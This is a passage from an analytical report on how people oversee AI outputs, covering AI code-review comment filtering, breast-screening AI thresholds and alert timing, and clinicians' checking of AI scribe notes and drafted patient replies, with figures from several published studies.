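Tricorder let each project choose optional checkers, but it did not let individual programmers hide results. One reason was that a programmer who hid a warning might keep adding a pattern that a colleague who still saw the warning kept removing.

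The other reason was that private settings concealed faults in the checkers, because users who could hide bad results had little reason to report them. In a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), Sadowski recalls that Google's review tool once let users suppress particular checkers. When Google removed this option, users immediately complained. Their complaints revealed that the C++ checker was also running on files in another language, Objective-C, where its results were useless, and that the HTML checker was rarely helpful. Google turned the HTML checker off.

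This argument is strong when the people who receive the complaints can fix the checker. It is weaker for a team that buys an AI reviewer, because the team cannot repair the model and may have to wait for the vendor to do so. Even then, a project-wide setting has an advantage over private ones, because colleagues can see what it hides and argue about it.

### What teams change, and when they ask for a review

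Sun, Kuang and colleagues studied 16 AI review tools that run as GitHub Actions, which projects use to automate tasks. They found 178 repositories that had set up one of these tools and had at least 50 pull requests. In 37.1% of these repositories, the tool had posted no comments.

The researchers sorted the optional settings into nine kinds:

- when the tool runs
- which files it reads
- how it connects to the model provider
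- which model it uses
- model parameters, such as randomness
- the prompt
- added context, such as the language for comments
- the form of the output
- miscellaneous options, such as a debugging mode.

Severity is not a separate category. Of the 178 repositories, 147 changed at least one optional setting from its default. The most common changes were adding context (103 repositories), usually to set the language, and choosing a different model (95). Seventy changed which files the tool read.

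After the initial setup, 110 repositories revised their configuration. Fifty changed the settings for when the tool ran, 25 changed the model, and 21 changed the prompt.

The study also measured whether comments led to changes. One language model identified the comments that made specific suggestions, and another compared those suggestions with later edits. Programmers acted on 60% of human comments, but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool.

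Programmers acted on 14.4% of specific suggestions when someone triggered the review manually and 9.0% when it ran automatically. The researchers suggest that automatic reviews produce so much feedback that people become less willing to respond. Another explanation is that a programmer who requests a review already wants advice and has time to use it.

The evidence for either explanation is weak. Only 104 suggestions came from manual reviews, and the overall difference was not statistically significant, although it was significant for each of the two tools that had both manual and automatic reviews. The researchers also counted a review as manual whenever the configuration set an extra condition for running it, so a rule that skipped drafts could have made a review count as manual. A CodeRabbit tool that ran only automatically did better than either group, at 25.7%.

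Even if the difference between ChatGPT-CodeReview's rates for manual reviews (12.8%) and automatic ones (6.8%) is real, manual reviews would not necessarily lead to more repairs. By the filtering condition, they would do so only if programmers requested them for changes containing more than 53% of the problems the tool could find. Programmers who mostly asked about code they already doubted might reach that share, but they would miss the bugs in code they felt sure of.

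Programmers' experience mattered more clearly. Those with up to 124 earlier contributions to a project acted on 16.1% of specific AI suggestions, while those with more than 1,013 acted on 3.3%. The researchers recommend aiming AI reviews at newer contributors. A project could do this with a shared rule visible to everyone, rather than a private filter for each programmer. But experienced programmers may be quicker to dismiss advice, so their low rate does not show that the comments on their code were wrong.

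### Why programmers reject comments

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied programmers' replies to 31,073 CodeRabbit comments from 239 open-source projects. They classified a sample by hand and the rest with a language model, whose labels agreed substantially with theirs. Programmers accepted 36.4% of these comments, rejected 56.3%, and discussed the other 7.3% with colleagues.

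The table shows the reasons for the 17,500 rejections and, in the last column, which control might have prevented them.

| Reason for rejection | Share | Control that might help |
|---|---|---|
| The problem was not real | 43.3% | A check on the comment's accuracy |
| The programmer had chosen a simpler or temporary solution on purpose | 23.7% | A guideline for prototypes or test code |
| The programmer preferred another style | 18.3% | A written style guide |
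| The comment was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% | An instruction to stay within that purpose |
| Someone had already dealt with the issue | 4.7% | Access to earlier discussions and open issues |

Scope settings and guidelines could therefore address at most about half of the rejections. They do little about false alarms, which were the largest group. In 43.4% of the false alarms, CodeRabbit had misunderstood the code it was reviewing, so a narrower list of files would not have helped.

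Comments outside the purpose of a change are also hard to filter. When one programmer was reorganising the part of a budgeting program that displays the budget's name, CodeRabbit warned that some of the styling code might not work. He replied that this was beyond the scope of the change. A path filter could have removed the comment only by excluding the file he wanted reviewed. He did not say the warning was wrong, so filtering it out might have hidden a real problem that belonged in another change.

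Hiding comments on maintainability, such as the structure of the code, would barely have changed the share of comments that programmers accepted. They accepted 35.8% of maintainability comments and 36.5% of comments about how the program functions. They rejected 35.1% of the functional comments as invalid, compared with 25.1% of the maintainability comments. A team that kept only the functional comments would see about a quarter fewer comments but would reject a larger share of them as invalid.

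Part of the problem may shrink over time, as the share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years of the study. Meanwhile, a growing share of rejections came from comments that were valid but did not fit the programmer's intentions. Written guidelines are better suited to addressing that mismatch.

### Filters that judge each comment

ByteDance's code review system, BitsAI-CR, uses both rules and a second model to remove bad comments. The first model works from 219 rules, and operators can block a category of rules without retraining it. Because that model often invented problems or got facts wrong, the second model reads each comment and decides whether to keep it. ByteDance reports that, at best, 75% of the resulting comments were correct.

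Sun, Xu and colleagues put precision ahead of recall because programmers who received many comments tended to ignore all of them, and inaccurate comments early on damaged their trust in the tool. They also note that recall is hard to measure, since many defects appear only after the code has been in use for a long time.

To find out whether programmers use the comments, ByteDance tracks how often they later edit a flagged line. For Go, its main programming language, the figure was 26.7%. The measure is rough because a programmer may edit the line for another reason or fix the problem elsewhere. Even so, it suggests that many correct comments lead to no change, and BitsAI-CR would far exceed Google's 10% limit.

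ByteDance also uses this figure to choose rules. It removes rules whose comments are usually correct but rarely lead to edits, because it considers them low in value. This makes sense for formatting rules, but it could also remove important ones. Programmers edited 31.5% of lines flagged for spelling mistakes but only 11.5% of those flagged for SQL injection, a flaw that can let an attacker read or alter a database. The SQL figure is unreliable, though, since it probably represents 3 edits out of 26 comments.

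The final step of BitsAI-CR can also hide problems, because when several comments are similar, it keeps only one, chosen at random. If a programmer has made the same mistake in five places, she may see one comment and fix only that instance.

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters that the software company Atlassian uses in its own AI reviewer. The first uses a language model to check whether a comment fits the code. The second is a smaller model trained on more than 50,000 past comments, labelled by whether they led to a code change. In one week of July 2025, 38.7% of the comments that passed both filters led to changes, compared with 44.45% of human comments.

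Atlassian also compared pull requests with and without the tool's comments. Those with the tool's comments took a median of 14.35 hours to complete, compared with 20.73 hours for the others, and had 35.6% fewer human comments. The two groups may have contained different kinds of work, although both measures also fell across the company after it introduced the tool widely. Reviewers may have commented less because the tool saved them work, or because they looked less closely when it had already commented.

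In a separate test, the team ran the reviewer on old changes and counted how often it made the same point as a human reviewer in roughly the same place. Filtering cut the share of pull requests with at least one such match from 22% to 7%.

The filters seem to have removed a larger share of the matching comments than of the others. Matching comments fell from 13% of the generated comments to 4%, and the rest fell from 86% to 40%. If all four figures are shares of the original comments, as the totals suggest, the filters kept about 31% of the matching comments and 47% of the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that the second filter raised the share of matching comments by 15 percentage points.

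A comment can be useful even if no human made it, so the number of lost matches doesn't directly measure how many defects were lost. But if the filters removed real problems at the same rate as matches, programmers would have to act on the remaining problems more than three times as often to fix as many as before.

Lin and colleagues tested a similar idea by training small models to predict which CodeRabbit comments programmers would reject. The best model identified 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. The researchers suggest using such a model to filter out bad comments before programmers see them.

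These figures imply that the filter would hide more than half of the useful comments. At the full study's rate, programmers would reject 563 of every 1,000 comments. The filter would hide about 490 of these, but also about 230 of the 437 that programmers would have accepted or discussed. The tool would still look much better, because the share of comments that programmers accepted or discussed would rise from 44% to 74% among the 280 left.

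Training a filter on past reactions also carries the same risk as training on drug-alert overrides. If programmers often ignore a kind of security warning, the filter will learn to hide it.

### Who checks the severity label?

The same model often produces both a finding and its severity label, so one mistake about the code can make both wrong. In one case from Lin and colleagues, CodeRabbit reported that a loop would request pages forever and labeled the finding "Critical". The programmer explained that the server decides whether there is another page, so the loop would stop. A filter that showed only critical comments would have kept this false alarm.

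One example cannot show how often the labels are wrong. Lin and colleagues analysed replies by type of problem but not by CodeRabbit's severity label, so their results do not show whether "Critical" comments are right more often than minor ones. Even a comparison by severity label would test only the comments that programmers saw.

ByteDance avoids part of this problem by writing severity levels into its rules, so the model does not have to judge each case. But a fixed level cannot reflect context, which is also a weakness of the standard severity ranks for drug interactions. In one of ByteDance's examples, BitsAI-CR finds the variable name "radious" where the programmer meant "radius" and reports a spelling error of medium severity. The Go compiler would normally catch this mistake anyway, but it would miss a misspelling that matched another variable.

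A team could test the tool's severity labels by removing them from a sample of comments at every level, including hidden ones, and asking experienced programmers to rate how serious each problem is. The team would then compare those ratings with the tool's. The most useful result would be the share of serious problems that the tool had ranked too low to show.

### Why acceptance rates miss defects

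An acceptance rate is the number of accepted comments divided by the number that programmers saw or answered, so it does not count defects that the tool never reported. Suppose a change contains ten defects. One tool posts four comments, two of which identify real defects, and another posts sixteen, eight of which do. If the programmer accepts exactly the correct ones, both tools have an acceptance rate of 50%, but the first missed eight defects and the second missed two.

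The acceptance rate can be misleading even for comments that programmers saw. CodeRabbit posted 332,693 comments in the projects that Lin and colleagues studied, and fewer than one in ten received a reply. The data therefore leave out both programmers who fixed a bug without replying and those who ignored the comment. Depending on what happened after the unanswered comments, the true acceptance rate could be between 3% and 94%.

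To estimate how many defects a tool misses, a team needs evidence beyond the comments the tool posts. The team can plant known bugs in test changes and count how many the tool reports, although planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones. It can also trace later failures to the changes that caused them and check whether the tool had commented, but this may take months. Reading a sample of suppressed comments is faster, and CodeRabbit users can do this by turning on a list that is off by default. This would reveal defects the tool found but suppressed, but not those it didn't detect.

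## Breast-screening AI: setting the threshold and the timing of alerts

Breast-screening programmes can count many of the cancers they miss, which is rarely possible for problems missed in code review. If radiologists clear a woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) and a doctor diagnoses breast cancer before her next screening is due, the programme records an interval cancer. Some interval cancers were not visible on the mammogram, but a good reading system should still reduce their number. Researchers can therefore test not only whether radiologists accept an AI system's advice but also whether the system misses fewer cancers, although the second test takes years.

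In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is called double reading. If the images still look suspicious after discussion, the programme recalls the woman, meaning it invites her back for more tests. "Recall" can also mean the share of real problems that a system shows, which doctors call sensitivity. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall.

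### From a score to an action

A screening model usually analyses four images, two of each breast, and gives the examination a score. Depending on the product, the scale may run from 0 to 1, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. A higher score means the images are more suspicious, but a score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean a 30% chance of cancer.

The programme then sets thresholds that determine what happens at each score. It can tag examinations below a low threshold as normal, raise an alert about those above a high one, and show nothing for the rest. It can also use a threshold to decide whether one or two radiologists read the images. The programme can move a threshold by any amount because the score is continuous, unlike a severity tier.

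The table uses invented figures for 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. Nobody reads examinations that score below the threshold, and two radiologists read the others. Together they find 90% of the cancers in the examinations they read and wrongly recall 3% of the women without cancer.

| Threshold (0–100) | Examinations read | Readings | Women recalled without cancer | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
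| None | 10,000 | 20,000 | 298 | 6 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 178 | 7 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 118 | 9 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 44 | 17 |

A threshold of 10 saves 8,000 readings and 120 unnecessary recalls, and misses one more cancer. Raising the threshold from 30 to 60 saves another 5,000 readings and 74 recalls but misses eight more cancers. The table assumes that radiologists read equally well at every threshold. In practice they may become more alert when a larger share of the images contains cancer, or less careful if they come to rely on the software.

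### PRAIM: a tag before reading and an alert after it

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either found it suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists decided whether to recall the woman.

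The software, Vara MG, came from a Berlin company whose staff were among the study's authors. It used one model tuned to miss few cancers and another tuned to raise few false alarms. The first tagged about 60% of examinations as normal, and radiologists saw this tag in their worklist before opening the images. The second picked out the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists saw no AI output for the rest.

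Vara's "safety net" alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged one of these highly suspicious examinations to be normal. It marked the suspicious area and prompted her to look again. She could then change her assessment or reject the suggestion.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

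Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored above the alert threshold. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, because radiologists did not need it when they were already suspicious. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The override rate was about 52%, far below the rates of around 90% in several of the drug-alert studies. Alerts appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with no AI output.

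Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist could have found some of them. But 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000, so most would probably have been missed.

It is less certain how much these women benefited. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do harm. Across the whole study, DCIS accounted for 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant on its own. The results also do not show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The researchers planned to follow these women for two to three years to find out.

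The "normal" tag carried the opposite risk, that radiologists would read too quickly. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations. They still sent 8,032 of these examinations to a consensus conference and found 20 cancers, so they did not treat the tag as final.

But radiologists in the AI group found fewer cancers in examinations tagged as normal than radiologists who worked without the AI display. The software also scored the control group's examinations, without showing the results, and tagged 107,164 of them as normal. Radiologists found 25 cancers in those examinations, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 among the tagged examinations in the AI group. This could be automation bias. However, the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of the women with normal tags, which would be unexpected if its radiologists had simply accepted the tags. With only 45 cancers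 and different mixes of radiologists, the gap could also have other causes.

### When radiologists decide whether to use the AI

In PRAIM, radiologists chose between the AI viewer and their usual one for each examination, so women were not randomly assigned to groups. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report from the AI viewer. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose, and some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest.

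They did this because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because a consensus conference ran more smoothly if everyone had made their notes in the same program. But this habit moved easy cases into the AI group and likely cancers into the control group, so the researchers had to abandon their original analysis. They instead gave the most weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's tag.

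Before the correction, the AI group's detection rate was about 8% higher rather than 17.6%, and its recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The researchers tested their method on a comparison where there should have been no effect and found a difference of 0.8%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. This result suggests that the method has no large error, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Detection probably improved, since the alerts led directly to cancer diagnoses, but the size of the gain depends on the statistical model.

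Choosing the viewer without AI also switched off the alert, so radiologists who used the AI only for easy cases lost its help on the cases where it could have helped most. In the control group, 3,140 examinations scored above the alert threshold, but nobody saw a warning. If alerts there had led to cancer diagnoses as often as in the AI group, radiologists would have found about 160 more cancers.

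A programme could let radiologists keep choosing their viewer and make that choice safer by running the safety net in every viewer. Researchers who want a fair comparison could hide the tag until the radiologist has chosen a viewer.

### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's main weakness by randomly assigning women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Its software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the scores, and the software could also mark suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 to 10.

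This rule directed second readings to the examinations where most of the cancers were. In an early analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group, and Springer Medicine reports that 208 of them were in examinations with a score of 10. The detection rate in those examinations was 72.3 per 1,000, which implies that about 7% of the group had two readers. In the 490 examinations that the AI ranked as the riskiest 1%, radiologists recalled 189 women, and 136 of them had cancer.

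The final analysis covers 105,915 women. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The saving follows almost directly from the threshold. If 7% of examinations need two readings and the rest need one, the total falls by about 46%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, therefore treats the workload saving as something the operator sets rather than a property of the technology. Sending examinations that score 9 to two readers as well would reduce the saving, whether or not it found more cancers.

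*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial was designed to check that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The estimate was a 12% fall, with a margin of error from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial only narrowly ruled out an increase above 20%.

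Lund University led the trial, and its announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the comparison group had 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers and fewer of the aggressive types, but the researchers present these comparisons as descriptive.

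Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% while specificity stayed at 98.5%. Most of the rise came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If the AI group had kept its lower rate of interval cancers but found only 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, its sensitivity would have been about 76%. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening without harm from the delay, or might never have caused symptoms. The expert panel takes a more favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial is strong evidence that a programme can use AI to replace most second readings without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence that it will miss fewer.

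### Before or after the radiologist's own judgement

MASAI's radiologists could see Transpara's scores and marks while they read, whereas Vara's alert appeared only after the radiologist had made a decision. The later alert has a clear advantage because the radiologist has to search the images herself, and the alert cannot lead her to drop a suspicion she already has. But it cannot prevent an unnecessary recall, because it appears only when she sees nothing wrong. Vara relied on its "normal" tag for that, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may work partly by exploiting automation bias.

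Another approach is to send the alert to other people. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a score above a preset level sent the examination to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had passed it. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar arrangement in Hungary, which could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading alone. No single tired or defensive reader can dismiss such an alert, but every false alarm takes up several people's time.

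None of these studies randomly varied the timing of the alert while keeping the software and threshold the same. The case for late alerts therefore rests on PRAIM's good results and on what psychologists know about automation bias.

### Why a threshold can fail elsewhere

A threshold set at one site works at another only if the model's scores mean the same thing at both. They may not, because the model analyses processed images, and mammography machines vary in how they process images.

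At its preset threshold, Mia, a commercial system made by Kheiron, would have recalled 47.7% of women when tested on past mammograms from the screening service in Grampian, Scotland. The service itself recalled 5.0%. Kheiron calculated a new threshold from local data, but the recall rate then jumped on a different date for each mammography machine, which coincided with a software upgrade on that machine. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. Mia had not changed, and the first human reader's accuracy hardly changed.

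Separate thresholds for the two software versions lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, but Mia also missed more cancers. Of 303 cancers that the service had found at screening, Mia flagged 298 at the preset threshold and 277 at the new ones. With the new thresholds, it made about 760 fewer unnecessary recalls for each additional cancer it missed.

In a study from Mia's maker, Sharma and Ng (2023) concluded that the system could work across different screening programmes, machines and countries. The two findings are compatible if "work" includes adjusting the threshold for each site. A hospital that kept the preset threshold would have had very different results from one that adjusted it.

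In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three kinds of machine. They compared a shared threshold score of 23 out of 100 with the best threshold for each kind. The table includes only cancers that radiologists found at screening.

| Machine | Own threshold | Flagged at 23 | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
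|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 37 | 23.5% | 12.9% | 60 of 62 | 58 of 62 |
| Philips | 16 | 5.0% | 8.4% | 21 of 33 | 25 of 33 |
| GE | 30 | 22.7% | 17.2% | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All | – | 18.6% | 12.7% | 99 of 115 | 101 of 115 |

With separate thresholds, the AI flagged nearly a third fewer examinations and caught two more cancers overall, but it still missed almost a quarter of the cancers on the Philips machine. Changing a threshold cannot help much when the model gives cancers and healthy breasts similar scores. The researchers suggest that a programme may have to stop using the AI on a machine where this happens. Their figures probably overstate the benefit of separate thresholds somewhat, because they chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms.

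Thresholds can also go out of date. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's system silently at two London screening services, so it had no effect on patients. They had set each service's threshold using data from about 2016. Within two weeks in the winter of 2023–24, the AI's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

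The team had aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, so it raised both thresholds. One service then met the target, with recall rates of 6.7% for the AI and 4.7% for the reader. The other did not, with rates of 10% and 4.7%. The team had to rely on recall rates because it would not know about missed cancers for years. A recall rate gives early warning of too many false alarms, but it can be normal even when the AI flags the wrong women.

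Updating the AI can shift the scores too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of the same product on Norwegian data. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A programme that uses MASAI's rule with the newer version is therefore running a somewhat different system from the one in the trial.

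Such differences may be common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output of Artificial Intelligence Software* covered 498 machines in the UK and found a range of image-processing versions and settings, but did not measure how they affected any AI.

### Who should choose the threshold

Grampian's experience is a strong argument against using the manufacturer's preset threshold without checking it. The manufacturer knows the model best, has data from many sites, and can test a threshold before any patient depends on it. But it doesn't bear the consequences when a service has too few radiologists to handle the alerts.

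Radiologists know their own weaknesses, and one who tends to miss faint signs might want more alerts. But if each radiologist set a personal threshold, a woman's chance of recall would depend even more on who read her mammogram. Radiologists also see too few cancers to tell whether a personal threshold works. Kelly and colleagues estimate that it takes 10,000 to 15,000 examinations to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. A radiologist who reads 5,000 a year would need two to three years, and a software upgrade could make the result obsolete before then.

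The screening programme is better placed to set the threshold. It knows how many women it can recall, can link mammograms to later cancers, and can apply the same rule to everyone. It should also decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer found, which is a question of values as well as statistics.

Statistical methods can hide that decision. Blum and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a standard method that sounds neutral. The method gives the two rates equal weight, and their data contained 130 cancers and 22,543 examinations without cancer, so it accepted up to 173 false alarms to find one more cancer. A programme might accept more or fewer, but it should choose the number deliberately.

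A single site may still lack the data and skills to do this. In the Swiss study, the GE machine had only 20 screen-detected cancers for setting its threshold. A national programme could pool results from machines of the same model and software version, ask manufacturers to propose thresholds, and retest those thresholds after every upgrade. Radiologists could still reject any alert, and they would need to know which machine took each image because the best threshold differs between machines. In the Swiss programme, a score of 20 was above the best threshold for the Philips machine but well below that for the Siemens machine.

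## Approving AI drafts before they enter a medical record

An ambient AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check, whereas breast-screening software scores an image and leaves a radiologist to decide what it shows. Software similar to the scribe drafts replies to patients who message their doctor through an online portal. Both kinds of draft wait for a clinician to sign or send them, so their safety depends on how well the clinician reads them.

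### From conversation to signature

Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript. A language model then condenses the transcript into a note, often following a template. Some products also suggest clinical codes, letters or follow-up tasks. The clinician reads the draft, edits it and signs it into the patient's record.

A mistake in the transcript can carry through to the note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a cardiology clinic, describes an AI scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart medicine, into "patient reports no fun". The clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the draft for a patient who had described a history of cancer. A doctor would notice the garbled drug names at once, but the chemotherapy line is easier to miss because it reads like something a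 doctor would write.

Products differ in what they let clinicians see and edit. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists questions for hospitals to ask suppliers, such as whether clinicians can correct the transcript (including words credited to the wrong speaker), still read it once the summary is ready, review the clinical codes, and control what goes into other systems. If the product hides the transcript, clinicians can check the note only against their memory. If it handles codes separately, they may correct a sentence in the note without correcting the matching code.

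AI systems can also draft replies to patients' written messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that most live pilots ran inside the message inbox of Epic, a widely used record system, and often combined GPT-4 with the hospital's own customisation. The clinician can edit the draft before sending it, or ignore it and write her own. When she checks a note, she was present at the conversation it describes, but to judge a reply she has to work out what the patient's symptoms mean.

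### What the signature attests to

NHS England first issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025, as HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reports. The second version tells organisations to make sure users review and approve every output before any further action. It identifies automation bias as a risk and recommends regular audits of the notes.

A companion document, NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, requires the clinician to check the draft every time she uses the scribe, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and to correct any errors before the text enters the record. If the scribe has translated the consultation, someone who understands the language may need to confirm the translation. The clinician should also remove details about other people that she would have left out of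 a handwritten note. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) dates the newest guidance to April 2026.

NHS England suggests ending a letter with a line stating that an ambient scribe helped to write it and that a professional has reviewed it and takes responsibility for its content. The signature does not show how thorough the review was, because a doctor who skimmed the first paragraph would sign the same line as one who compared every sentence with the transcript. Signing also does not necessarily transfer all the legal risk to the doctor, because the hospital may still be liable for a claim.

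Once the clinician has signed off the summary, the organisation can delete the recording and transcript and keep only the summary in the record. It may keep the recording and transcript longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deleting them protects the patient's privacy but also destroys evidence. If the unedited draft is also deleted, someone who later finds a wrong dose cannot tell whether the doctor misspoke, the software invented the figure, or the doctor typed it in while editing.

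Hospitals could instead keep the recording, transcript and draft for a random sample of notes, for a limited time. They would have to tell patients about this, because NHS England suggests promising them at the start of an appointment that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check drafts in a simulation that appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary-care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, editing the replies as needed before "sending" them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the drafts:

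- a misspelled medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four drafts. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child.

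For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the doctors (at most nine) sent it without any edits, while at least 13 left its error in place. At least four doctors therefore edited each faulty draft and still sent the error. A hospital that uses edits to measure whether doctors are checking drafts would have counted those doctors as careful.

The doctors' opinion of the tool was much better than their results with it. In a survey after the task, 95% said the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, and 80% that they reduced their mental workload. Fewer called them safe to use (75%), empathetic (75%) or accurate (70%). A hospital that asked its doctors whether they trusted the drafts would have learned almost nothing about how many errors the doctors were sending.

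The study was small and had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, some of whom might also have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis. The doctors in the study also knew that no real patient was waiting for an answer, which may have made them less careful. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained a significant error, and, as with the pilots in the first section, attention may be worse where errors are rarer. Biro and colleagues suggest that even at this error rate the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

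A catch rate of one-third also makes the approval gate much less valuable. With the first section's invented figures, approval is worth the doctor's time only if she catches more than 30% of the errors, so catching a third would barely justify it.

### Errors and edits in real notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The doctors looked for errors in a sample of their own drafts and rated each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The table covers the 356 drafts they assessed, and serious errors are those rated 4 or 5 out of 5.

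| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a serious error of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Information left out | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Information nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information included by accident or credited to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Possible bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but invented information was more often serious. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one serious error.

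The true rate could be higher, because the doctors could report only the errors they noticed. They had been in the room and knew they were looking for mistakes, which should have made them better at finding them than the doctors in the simulation. But they were usually working from memory, a median of about four hours after the visit.

The amount of editing varied widely between doctors. Across the 960 notes with usable data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. One doctor changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. Leaving a note untouched is not necessarily careless, since 68% of the assessed drafts had no reported problem. A doctor who edits heavily may be correcting style more than facts. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both the share of words changed and the share of notes left untouched over time, which makes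 more sense than judging a doctor by one of them. If a doctor who used to edit most of her notes stops editing them, a reviewer can check whether the scribe has improved or she has stopped reading closely.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared the transcript, the AI draft and the final note for 248 emergency visits at a Melbourne hospital. Doctors made 872 additions to the drafts and 271 deletions. The researchers used a language model to decide whether the transcript already contained the information in each addition. By their count, 722 additions (83%) restored information that was in the transcript but that the scribe had left out of the draft.

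The measured quality of AI notes depends on what researchers compare them with. In a randomised trial at the University of Wisconsin, AI notes received average scores of 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 across aspects of quality, according to Consultant360. But *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (University of Washington, 2026) reports a study in which AI notes were consistently worse than clinicians' own, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Both results can be right, because a note can score well on a five-point scale and still be worse than the one a doctor would have written.

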